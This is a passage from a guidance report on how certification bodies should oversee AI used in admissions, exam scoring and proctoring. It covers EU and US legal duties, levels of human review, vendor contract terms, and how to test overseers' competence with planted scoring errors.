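| What the AI does for the Board | Closest example | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends admitting or refusing an applicant | System that evaluates applications for admission | High-risk |
| Sorts applications by type and finds duplicates | Organiser of admissions data | Exempt: narrow procedural task |
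| Proposes marks for the case answers | Grading system for exams that count towards a final result | High-risk |
| Calculates the total from marks already awarded | Grade calculator | Exempt: narrow procedural task |
| Finds examiners whose marking has shifted | Review tool for teachers' grading | Exempt: detects decision patterns |
| Checks finished questions for ambiguous wording | Exam quality checker | Exempt: improves completed human work |
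| Flags suspicious behaviour during the examination | Proctoring system for a certification exam | High-risk |
| Compares the candidate's face with her identity document | Identity verification | Exempt, if a human proctor decides what follows |

The examples do not include drafting new questions. The exemption for the quality checker applies only if a teacher wrote the exam first, so it does not cover a first draft by a language model. But the Commission does exempt a tool that generates questions for an educator to use in judging a student's readiness, because that is preparation. Question drafting is probably exempt too, since the Act regulates systems that judge individuals and drafting a question does not involve judging anyone. This is odd, because a wrong answer key harms far more candidates than a false flag.

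In the Commission's example, an admissions chatbot is outside point 3 because it gives only general information. If the Board's chatbot answers questions like Petrie's about her army experience, it is giving personal advice on eligibility, so the example does not apply.

In another example, a proctor notices a student behaving suspiciously and asks an AI system to confirm or dispel the suspicion. The European Commission exempts this system because it improves on something a person has already done. The Board could not rely on this exemption, because its software raises the flag before a person looks. The example is also doubtful, because a system that reports whether a student's behaviour is consistent with cheating evaluates her behaviour from her personal data. That sounds very much like profiling, and a system that profiles people cannot be exempt. The Commission may well change this example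 in the final version.

Data forensics, which starts only after the examination, is also hard to classify. The Commission excludes plagiarism checks on homework from the high-risk category because students write homework unsupervised. But it includes monitoring done after the event, and the Board's candidates sit a supervised examination, so it seems safer to assume that data forensics is high-risk.

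A certification body also can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into harmless parts. If several AI components together materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system. Suppose the Board's identity check, eligibility check and preliminary score all feed a program that recommends whether to certify. The identity check would be exempt by itself, but in this case it would be part of a high-risk system.

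### The ban on inferring emotions

Some proctoring products could claim to detect stress or nervousness from a candidate's face or voice. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in education institutions and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Human review does not make such a system lawful. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized enterprises.

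The ban raises the same question about the Board's status. If the Board is not an education institution, it may be free to use emotion inference in its examinations, but the European Commission notes that a system outside the ban can still be high-risk under a separate item on emotion recognition. Software that records where Petrie is looking is not emotion inference if it draws no conclusion about how she feels. A certification body should ask its proctoring company whether the software infers emotion, and have any such feature removed. It would lose little by doing so, because nervousness in an examination is very weak evidence of cheating.

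### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 governs the design of high-risk systems. The provider must build a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with safeguards that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It can build those safeguards into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

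- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The Board's examiner could not do most of this if the scoring model showed him only "13 out of 20". He would need at least the mark for each of Petrie's four answers, and preferably what the model had credited or missed. He would also need to be able to change the total to 14, and to suspend AI scoring for the whole sitting if he found the model was misreading diagrams. Article 14 covers only what the product allows, so a supplier could comply fully even if the examiners at the body using its product never change a score.

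Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The Board would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Authority is perhaps the most demanding of these requirements. An examiner who has taken a course on the model but needs a manager's permission to change a mark lacks the necessary authority. The Board would also have to monitor the system. If it had reason to think the system posed a risk, it would have to suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities. It would have to keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

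Article 26 also requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that they are using one. The deployer would therefore have to tell Petrie that a model helped to score her answers, whether or not she "interacts" with it, a point that ISO/IEC 17024 leaves unclear.

NCCA's Standard 5 requires much the same abilities in an overseer, but it makes the certification programme solely responsible for them. Sharing responsibility with the supplier helps small bodies, because the supplier must by law provide controls and instructions that the Board could hardly have negotiated by itself. The Board may lose this help if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to mark examinations. Under Article 25, an organisation that uses a system for a high-risk purpose its provider never intended can itself become the provider and have to meet Article 14. According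 to Legal 500, the amended Article 25 also requires written agreements with the suppliers of AI models and components, so a monthly subscription would not be enough.

### When the European duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged. Legal 500 warns against counting on another extension, because the new date is fixed whether or not technical standards are ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

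The duties will apply to a system on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A scoring model that the Board starts using in early 2027 might therefore stay outside the rules for years. But if the Board follows Krishna's advice to unlock the model at intervals and update it, a large enough update could count as a significant change. Even so, it would be worse for its candidates if a body stopped improving its model to avoid the Act.

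Two lighter duties already apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, people who use a chatbot, including the one on the Board's website, must be able to know that it is AI. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. According to Legal 500, the amended rule does not guarantee a specific level of understanding, so it requires much less than Article 26 will require of overseers.

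### United States law

The Americans with Disabilities Act applies most directly to certification. Section 309 requires anyone who offers examinations for professional or trade certification to make them accessible to people with disabilities or offer an accessible alternative. The Justice Department's regulation requires the results to reflect the knowledge or skill the examination is meant to measure, rather than a candidate's impaired sight, hearing, speech or hand movement, unless the examination is meant to measure those abilities.

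These rules don't mention AI or require a human reviewer, but they are relevant to both. Proctoring software may flag a candidate with a tic for looking away, or one who reads questions aloud because of dyslexia. If the Board cancelled their scores based on those flags, it could hardly claim that the results reflected their knowledge of pumps. A proctor who knows about the accommodation can dismiss such a flag in seconds. The regulation also tells examining bodies to give considerable weight to accommodations a candidate previously received in similar settings, so software that rejected every accommodation request without a recent diagnosis would be risky.

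Facial comparison is subject to biometric privacy law in some states. The strictest is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before scanning a candidate's face, a private organisation must tell her in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain her written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. Candidates can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Earlier case law allowed a claim for every scan, but a 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery. If 100 of the Board's candidates sat the examination in Illinois without signing a release, the Board could owe $100,000 if found negligent. Universities sued over remote proctoring have used an exemption for financial institutions, as Bradley University did in 2022, but a certification body that makes no student loans would struggle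 to do the same. Texas also restricts the collection of face scans, but only its attorney general can enforce the law.

State laws on automated decisions are less settled and mostly apply to other organizations. New York City's rule on audits of hiring software and Illinois's 2026 rules on AI in employment apply to employers, so they affect the Board mainly when it hires staff. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 that covers consequential decisions in areas including education and employment. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 and kept debating whether to replace it, so the 2024 text is not a safe basis for a procedure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order did not repeal any of them.

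From 1 January 2027, California privacy regulations adopted in 2025 require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to tell people in advance, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Significant decisions include those about educational credentials such as a degree, diploma or certificate but, as under the European rules, a professional certification may not count as educational. Many certification bodies are not covered because the statute generally applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size.

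California also treats human review in the opposite way to the EU. Its rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a system with real human involvement falls outside them. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An examiner who read Petrie's answers and was free to change the 13 would meet that test, but one who approved a few hundred scores in an afternoon without opening the answers would not.

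## Choosing how much human review each use of AI needs

An examiner can easily meet California's test for one answer, but can hardly meet it for thousands in a row. A certification body has limited examiner hours, so it has to decide which AI outputs examiners should review. To do that, it needs to know where it uses AI, and its own managers may be unaware of some of that use.

### Listing every use of AI

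The list, often called an AI register, should have one entry for each use rather than one for each product. A single proctoring product may compare faces, listen for voices and rank recordings by how suspicious they look, and a mistake in each causes different harm. ANSI suggests recording the purpose, data sources and limitations of each system. For oversight, an entry also needs the supplier, the version in use, the decision the output informs, the person who can override it and the level of review.

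Some uses of AI are less obvious than question drafting and essay scoring. Those that ETS, the American testing organisation, saw in 2025 include reviewing questions, checking alignment, managing meetings and summarising data. Meazure Learning's *4 Tensions Shaping Credentialing in 2026* describes AI as already embedded in job analysis, psychometric modelling, proctoring, exam forensics and question development. Meazure sells testing services and has an interest in making this sound normal, but its clients should at least ask which of those steps use AI in their own programmes.

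AI also turns up in software that an organisation has used for years. Several respondents to the spring 2026 round of the *GenAI Survey for Higher Education Assessment Professionals* had noticed generative AI features in Qualtrics, Excel, Zoom and Blackboard Ultra. If the Board runs its job analysis survey in Qualtrics and an update adds a button that summarises comments, an employee who presses it has brought AI into the job analysis without anyone deciding to. Martin Melconian argues in *What the New Standard Means for Certification Bodies* (2026) that a certification body is as accountable for a feature added by a vendor's update as for one it built. He runs a firm that sells AI integration to certification bodies, but NCCA's rule on vendors leads to the same conclusion.

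The Board can start with the list of outsourced providers that the ISO (2025) draft requires. It can ask each provider what AI the service contains, ask its own staff what AI they use (including free chatbots), and ask both again after major software updates.

### Adaptive tests and other borderline cases

NCCA's exclusion for software that follows predefined rules covers adaptive tests and automated test assembly. It also covers multi-stage tests, which adapt in blocks of questions, and linear on-the-fly testing, which gives each candidate a different test built to the same specification.

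An adaptive test shows why predefined rules matter. Psychometricians first estimate the difficulty of each question, *b*, from earlier candidates' answers. In the simplest common model, a candidate of ability *θ* answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)). After each answer, the program estimates *θ* again and looks for a question with *b* close to it, because a question that the candidate has an even chance of answering correctly reveals the most about her ability. A psychometrician with the same answers and settings can repeat the calculation and see why the program chose a question, but nobody can do the same for an essay score from a language model.

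Still, NCCA counts even chatbots that follow a script as AI, so "predefined rules" doesn't work as a general test. Asking what the output replaces is more useful. Test assembly software chooses among questions that experts have already approved, whereas an expert system that refuses an applicant replaces a judgement about a person. A sensible working rule, which goes beyond NCCA's text, is to list any software whose output nobody can reproduce from stated rules, and any software that replaces an expert's judgement about a person or a question.

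The rule applies to each function separately, so only some of an examination's functions may belong on the list. In 2011 Journal of Accountancy described an American accountancy examination that used multi-stage testing and also had software score essays on their organisation, development and use of language. Only the essay scoring would go on the list. Similarly, if test assembly software used a language model to estimate the difficulty of questions no candidate had answered, only the estimating would need an entry.

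Software that stays off the list still needs checking. In 2026 The Texas Tribune reported that content experts had rescored short typed answers in the state's school tests. The AI scoring engine had not marked these answers. About 27,200 students gained credit, or 1.7 per cent of the exams reviewed. The state's example of an answer that might deserve credit was "ferst" for "first". A borderline entry takes the Board a few minutes, so it should include one whenever it is unsure.

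### Four levels of review

AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* distinguishes between a person who approves each decision, a person who monitors the system as it runs, and broader control over how an organisation uses it. For certification, it helps to specify more precisely what the person reviews.

- **Human decision:** a person decides from the original evidence, and the AI's output is only one piece of information.
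- **Full approval:** the AI proposes a result, and a person approves or changes every one.
- **Defined cases:** a person reviews the outputs that meet criteria set in advance, and the rest stand.
- **Sample audit:** the outputs stand, and a person checks some of them periodically.

A person should make any decision that could cause serious and lasting harm. An accusation of cheating is the clearest case, and with 200 flags a year, the Board can have someone watch each recording and form their own judgment.

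Full approval is cheaper, but the reviewer starts from the AI's answer and may just accept it. Full approval therefore suits outputs whose errors an expert can easily see. A pump technician who works through a draft question will probably notice if its answer is wrong, and catching the error before the examination protects every candidate.

High volume gives a certification body reason to limit human review to defined cases or a sample audit. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 once a computer did the first scoring and people rescored a quarter of the answers. Reviewing defined cases works if the body can predict where errors will matter. A sample audit alone is reasonable only where mistakes do little damage or are easy to correct, because most of them will go uncorrected.

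| Use of AI | Level | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending that the body refuse an applicant | Human decision | Refusal shuts the applicant out, and each file is different |
| Flagging possible misconduct | Human decision | An accusation is hard to undo |
| Drafting questions | Full approval | One error reaches every candidate, but experts can spot it |
| Scoring written answers | Defined cases, plus a sample audit | Volume is high, and small errors matter most near the passing score |
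| Answering a chatbot question about someone's own eligibility | Defined cases: a person answers all of these | A discouraged applicant leaves no refusal to review |
| Answering a chatbot question about fees or dates | Sample audit | The answer is easy to check and correct |

The same tool can need different levels of human review for different uses. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes two levels for the state's school tests. A computer first scores the essays in grades 3 to 8 and people check 10 per cent of them, but the computer and a person each score every grade 10 essay.

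The level of human review can also slip over time. According to Government Technology, New Jersey has moved away from having both a machine and a person evaluate each piece of writing. That may be justified if the two sets of scores agree closely enough, but a certification body should base such a change on its own results, not on general improvements in the technology. A new use of AI should start with more human review and move to less. When the accountancy examination added essays to a section in 2011, people had to score them all until there were enough answers to build a model.

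### What review costs at a larger body

The Board is small enough to read a great deal if it has to, so the workload examples from here on use a second, larger invented body, the Hospital Equipment Council ("the Council"). It runs 20,000 remote sittings a year, of which 14,000 end in a pass and 6,000 in a fail. AI scores one written task, worth 10 of the 100 marks, and the passing score is 70. An examiner needs six minutes to review an answer.

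| Answers reviewed | Number | Hours a year | What the review misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 2,000 | Errors that tired or trusting reviewers overlook |
| All fails | 6,000 | 600 | Passes that depend on an over-generous score |
| Those nearest the passing score | 2,400 | 240 | Large errors further from the passing score |
| A random sample | 300 | 30 | Nearly all individual errors |

One examiner would have to read 80 answers a day for 250 days to review everything. The Council could pay for that, but the examiner would probably not read the eightieth answer of the day as carefully as the first.

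Reviewing all fails would miss wrongful passes, as relying on appeals does, and the Council would end up certifying more people who should have failed. It would also waste much of the reviewers' time, because a candidate with fewer than 60 marks in total cannot reach 70 even with full marks for the written task. The Council could therefore leave out everyone below 60 without missing any wrongful fails caused by the AI. It should first check whether NCCA's Standards treat an ordinary fail as an adverse decision, because if they do, a person would have to lead a review of all 6,000 fails.

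An hour of review is most likely to change a result if it is spent on the 2,400 answers nearest the passing score. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that rescoring raised the scores on 22 of 59 tests resubmitted from a Texas high school, and seven students went from failing to passing. The district chose which tests to resubmit, so these figures can't be used to estimate the statewide error rate.

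But this review works only if errors are small. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, describes a technical fault that affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts. One essay had received 0 out of 7, and a school official who read it gave it 6. If the Council's AI gave 0 to an answer worth 9, a candidate who deserved 71 would get 62, and a reviewer who checked only totals within three marks of 70 would not see her answer. The Council could catch many such cases by also reviewing any written score that differs sharply from the candidate's multiple-choice results.

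Checking a random sample of 300 answers would give the Council an idea of how often the AI goes wrong, but would correct few of its errors. If 200 of the 20,000 scores were badly wrong, the sample would contain about three of them and the rest would go uncorrected. Larger samples can fail too. In Massachusetts, people were checking 10 per cent of the essays, but the state learned of the fault after a teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit her students' work. A 10 per cent sample spread evenly across the essays would have included about 140 of the faulty scores, but among 75,000 essays, reviewers could easily have mistaken them for ordinary disagreement between scorers.

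It makes sense to review both the answers closest to the passing score and a random sample. Journal of Accountancy's *How the CPA Exam is scored* (2017) explains that people regraded a random 5 per cent of the computer-scored writing, as well as the writing of every candidate close to the passing score. If the Council reviewed the 2,400 answers closest to the passing score and a random 300 from all sittings, about 36 answers would fall into both groups, leaving 2,664 to read. This would take 266 hours, about 13 per cent of the time needed to read every answer.

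The AI can also help choose which cases people review. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes an engine that estimates, for each answer, how likely its score is to match a person's. The agency sent human scorers the 10 per cent of answers with the lowest estimates, a random 10 per cent, and answers with odd vocabulary or unusual scores. The scorers did not see the engine's scores, and their own scores were the ones that counted. The agency had planned to send people about 25 per cent of answers, but it sent 28.2 per cent of 9.7 million. It had retrained the engine on that spring's answers, and both versions picked out doubtful cases. The Council should plan for some spare review time, since each extra percentage point would add 20 hours.

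### What the vendor contract must allow

This review is possible only if the vendor's product and contract allow it. AI Forum New Zealand recommends writing oversight requirements into procurement documents, which is much easier than asking for them after signing. The Council needs four things in particular.

**Access to logs.** For each answer, the Council needs a record of the AI's score, the model version, the time, and any change a person made. If the vendor sends only final totals, the Council can find candidates who scored near 70 but cannot tell which written scores look wrong. If the vendor deletes its logs after 90 days, a candidate who appeals in the fourth month may get no explanation of her score.

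**Notice of model changes.** Suppose the vendor updates the model in June without telling anyone, and the new version gives short answers one mark less. More candidates fail, and the Council may well conclude that this year's group is weaker. The contract should require perhaps 60 days' notice, a description of the change, and the right to keep the old version until the Council has validated the new one. It should also cover changes by the vendor's suppliers, since the vendor may have built its product on another company's language model. Texas changed its engine during the testing period, but it then rescored every answer with the new version, so all the scores came from the same model.

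**A working override and off switch.** An examiner might change a score from 5 to 7 on the vendor's screen, and an overnight update might then change it back. The Council should test for this by changing a dummy candidate's score and checking that the new score reaches the result letter. Switching the AI off also requires examiners to take over the marking. An average month brings about 1,670 answers, which would take about 167 hours to mark, so without examiners on call the Council would be under strong pressure to leave a faulty system running.

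**Test data by candidate group.** A vendor's model could agree with examiners on 90 per cent of answers overall, with 91 per cent agreement for most candidates but only 75 per cent for the one in twenty who write in a second language. Without separate results, the Council would not know which group's answers to review more closely. If the vendor has never collected this data, the contract should let the Council run the test itself.

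A small body may not get these terms, least of all from a large AI company with standard conditions. It can look for a specialist vendor or negotiate together with other certification bodies. If it holds ANAB accreditation, it should do this soon, because ANAB wants its accredited bodies to attest to their transition by 1 October 2027, according to Melconian. If no vendor will agree, the body has to make up for the weak contract with more review. A body that gets no notice of model changes cannot assume that last month's sample is any guide to this month's scores, so it should have people score the answers and use the AI, if at all, as a second opinion.

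## Qualifying the people who oversee the AI

Extra review makes up for a weak contract only if the reviewers can recognise wrong output. NCCA asks for "qualified human personnel" and ISO for "the necessary competence", but neither names a degree, licence or course that would count as proof. Each certification body has to decide what its overseers must be able to do and show an assessor that they can do it. Long experience in the certified profession is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because experienced professionals in several medical experiments accepted a good deal of wrong AI advice. A body should probably test its overseers as well as read their CVs.

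### What a certification body has to define and prove

In the published standard, ISO defines a qualification, separately from competence, as "demonstrated education, training or work experience". Clause 6.5(c) requires competence, so a qualification such as a certificate from a one-day AI course does not meet the requirement by itself. An examiner who took the course but still approves a score of 0 for a good answer is not competent.

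ISO's February 2025 draft requires a process for managing competence, in addition to written requirements and evidence for each person. The body must also give its people up-to-date written instructions on their duties and have access to enough competent people for the work. If only one of the Board's examiners can oversee the scoring model and he falls ill the week of the examination, the Board would have trouble meeting the last requirement even if his file is perfect.

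"Personnel" covers more than employees. Anastasopoulos lists examiners, question writers, subject-matter experts, invigilators, translators and contractors. The first person to look at a flag from Petrie's session may work for the proctoring company, but they still count as the Board's personnel, and the Board needs evidence that they can do the job.

The draft sets more detailed requirements for examiners than for invigilators. Examiners, who would include anyone correcting an AI's marks, must know the field, understand the scheme and be able to use the scoring procedures. The body must also monitor how reliable and fair their judgements are. Invigilators need only meet the general requirements and a rule on conflicts of interest. But a reviewer who wrongly upholds a flag does more damage than an examiner whose score is wrong by one mark, so the Board should monitor both.

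Accreditors will want evidence that overseers are competent. Under PJLA's *Update Notification #97* (2026), a body must train the staff affected by the new edition and verify their competence. It must also declare that it has determined what competence it needs and has enough competent people for its assessments. IAS's *Technical Note for AC474* (2026) advises bodies preparing for assessment to have current competence records, and reports that dealing with such matters in advance has often reduced the number of significant findings. A useful file on an overseer would include the role profile, training received, any conflicts of interest, and dated test results that identify the version of the AI system used.

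### A competence profile for four roles

The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how they handle personal data. It does not bind certification bodies, but it is unusually practical. One item is an up-to-date competency matrix for each function that deals with a critical system. The Board's matrix might look like this:

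| | Psychometrician | Subject-matter expert | Reviewer of proctoring flags | Appeals panel member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The profession** | Enough to discuss questions with technicians | Current practice in pump maintenance | Which tools and notes the examination allows | Enough to follow an expert's explanation |
| **Measurement** | Reliability, bias statistics, passing standards | The scoring guide, and what a barely competent technician can do | What counts as evidence of misconduct | How far a score can be off by chance |
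| **This system's known errors** | Drift after updates, groups the model scores differently | Answers the model marks too low or too high, plausible wrong keys | Harmless behaviour that sets off flags | Facts that AI summaries of a case leave out |
| **The candidate's rights** | Privacy of score data | No marks off for language the job does not need | Accommodations, privacy of recordings | Grounds for appeal, access to the evidence |
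| **Authority** | Hold back a whole set of scores | Change a score or reject a question | Dismiss a flag without asking a manager | Reverse the decision |
| **Time** | Enough to investigate odd results before release | Six minutes an answer | Enough to watch the recording around the flag | Enough to read the original file |

The row on known errors is the hardest to fill because general reading about AI doesn't cover them. A reviewer may know that facial comparison sometimes fails without knowing that the Board's product performs poorly in strong backlight. The Board has to collect such facts from its own validation studies, the supplier and earlier overrides.

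Each entry also needs rewriting as something an assessor could check. "Understands the limits of the scoring model" is too vague and could be replaced with "within an hour, finds at least seven of the ten answers that the model marked too low," which can be turned directly into a test.

A competence profile for overseers should include authority and time, because a knowledgeable overseer can achieve very little without them. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires overseers to have authority. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes Australia's Robodebt system, which compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax data between 2016 and 2019 and often issued debt notices based on mismatches. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because management set volume targets.

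Employers can put pressure on overseers without setting an explicit target. EDPS also reports experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals worked on hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from one that was not, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. An examiner who senses that the Board wants results quickly may well find fewer errors.

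The EDPS suggests stating the power to override the AI in the job description, setting a maximum workload for each shift, and letting operators stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. The Council could cap each examiner at 40 answers a day, or four hours of work at six minutes an answer. At that pace, the Council's 2,664 reviews would take one examiner about 67 working days, or four examiners about 17.

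### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Expertise helps people oversee AI, but it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The researchers gave them suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

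| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a certification body that tested its overseers only on good AI output could hardly tell a novice from a veteran. When the suggestions were wrong, the veterans were right more than twice as often as the novices, but still got more than half of the cases wrong. The system was simulated and made far more errors than a good product should, so these figures can't be used to estimate error rates in practice.

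*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than having no advice. It also cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong output more often, and in which people deferred more to the AI when its output was hard to check. By that measure, overseeing a decision to refuse an applicant with foreign training records is riskier than overseeing a question about the voltage of a pump battery. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI helped raise the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But even when AI helps experts overall, a supporting citation can make them much less likely to resist a wrong answer.

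*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without an AI model. The model showed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. If those 12 all fall among the 120, about one wrong prediction in ten led to such harm. This rate isn't directly comparable with the mammogram figures, which count every incorrect rating, including mistakes the radiologist would have made alone. Still, the trial suggests that experts using a good system can avoid most of the harm from its errors.

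None of these people were examiners. A scan for cancer usually has a correct reading, while two good examiners may disagree about whether an essay deserves a 6 or a 7. An examiner therefore has less to go on when she thinks the AI is wrong, and may be more inclined to let its score stand.

### What kind of training is worth paying for

Courses in general AI literacy are the easiest to buy, but the evidence for them is thin. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a study of 313 adults in the United States, recruited through a crowdsourcing site in December 2025. One group did an exercise in which they played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, 141 people in that group rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in the control group, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. However, these were self-ratings, and a person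 can feel better informed about AI and still approve a wrong score.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work suggests doctors who also receive AI-literacy training may benefit more from language models. This finding is tentative and concerns overall benefit, which can increase even if doctors miss more of the AI's mistakes.

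Practice on the system's actual failures has better support. EDPS cites research on the supervision of industrial plants in which people who encountered automation failures during training showed less automation bias. It recommends that training include sample cases the system got wrong and instructions on how to respond. Operators should also learn which kind of mistake matters more in their work, and have guidance on what counts as a good decision when there is no objective answer.

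The Council could do this in a morning, using 30 answers that the model scored incorrectly. Trainees would score each answer before seeing the model's mark, discuss any difference with an experienced examiner, and practise overriding the mark on the vendor's screen. The session could also include an hour on how language models work, but the Council should cut this first if time is short.

### A qualifying test with planted errors

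A planted error is a wrong AI output that the test's designers know about and the trainee does not. The Council could build a test from 100 written answers that the current model has scored, 20 of them wrongly and 80 correctly. To identify these, the Council has two experienced examiners mark each candidate answer independently, without seeing the model's score, and then settle any disagreement. It counts the model as wrong if the model's score differs from the examiners' agreed score by at least two marks out of ten.

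Real errors from validation make better test material than invented ones, which tend to be too obvious. The correctly marked answers should include some that look odd, such as a very short answer that deserves full marks. Otherwise, a trainee could pass by rejecting everything unusual. The trainee should not know how many errors there are and should get the usual six minutes per answer, so the test takes ten hours spread over at least two days.

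Suppose she finds 14 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 sound scores.

| | Trainee rejects the score | Trainee accepts the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| AI right | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Her **detection rate** is 14/20, or 70 per cent, which suggests that she would miss about 30 per cent of the model's mistakes. Her **false-override rate** is 4/80, or 5 per cent, which is the share of good scores she would wrongly reject. The Council needs both rates because a reviewer could catch every mistake by rejecting every score, or avoid all false overrides by accepting every score.

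Plain accuracy hides this. The trainee judged 90 of 100 cases correctly, but a person who accepted everything without reading would get 80. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement with the answer key, (14 + 76)/100 = 0.90. The chance agreement, *p*ₑ, comes from the totals. The key marks 20 per cent of the scores as wrong and the trainee rejects 18 per cent, so if her rejections had nothing to do with the answers, both would call a score wrong in 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036 of cases and right in 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.656. That makes *p*ₑ = 0.692, and

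κ = (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.208 / 0.308 ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A person who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. The trainee's score is about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa should not decide the result alone, because it does not distinguish between missing errors and wrongly rejecting sound scores. A trainee who found all 20 errors but wrongly rejected 13 sound scores would have practically the same kappa, 0.67, but would be a very different overseer. Kappa also depends on the share of scores that are wrong. If that share were only 5 per cent, someone who still found 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the sound scores would have a kappa of about 0.50. The Council can therefore compare kappas only between tests with the same share of errors.

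### Where to set the threshold

There is no standard passing score for such a test, but a certification body knows how to set one because it already does so for its candidates. It can give the test to several experienced examiners and ask a panel to estimate how a barely competent overseer would score. If the experienced examiners find 75 per cent of the errors, a passing score of 95 per cent would leave the Council with no overseers.

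The right balance between catching errors and avoiding false overrides depends on the work. In question review, the Board should aim for a high detection rate and can accept false overrides of 15 or 20 per cent, because a missed wrong answer key harms every candidate, while a wrongly rejected question only wastes a draft. The Board could also make it compulsory to catch certain errors, so that a reviewer who misses a wrong key on a drug-dose question fails whatever her other results.

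Falsely overriding a score also harms someone. Let *p* be the share of AI scores that are wrong in real work, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-override rate. The reviewer removes more errors than she adds only if *d* × *p* is greater than *f* × (1 − *p*). For the trainee, who detects 70 per cent of errors and overrides 5 per cent of correct scores, *p* must be above 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7 per cent. If the model is wrong on 5 per cent of the Council's 2,400 answers closest to the passing score, she would correct at most 84 of the 120 wrong scores and wrongly change 114 correct ones.

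So a trainee whose results look quite good could still make the scores slightly worse. The Council could require a false-override rate of 2 per cent, which would cut her 114 false overrides to about 46. Or it could pass her and have a second examiner check every change she proposes. Checking those 198 answers would take about 20 hours a year, which seems worthwhile to keep her 84 corrections.

Her 70 per cent detection rate is also uncertain. With only 20 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 48 to 85 per cent. With 100, the same result would give an interval of about 60 to 78 per cent. The Council can't reasonably ask trainees to sit a test five times as long, but it can treat the first result as provisional and add results from planted cases in her daily work. A trainee who falls short should get feedback, more practice and a new set of answers, since she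 will remember the old ones.

### When overseers stop doing the work themselves

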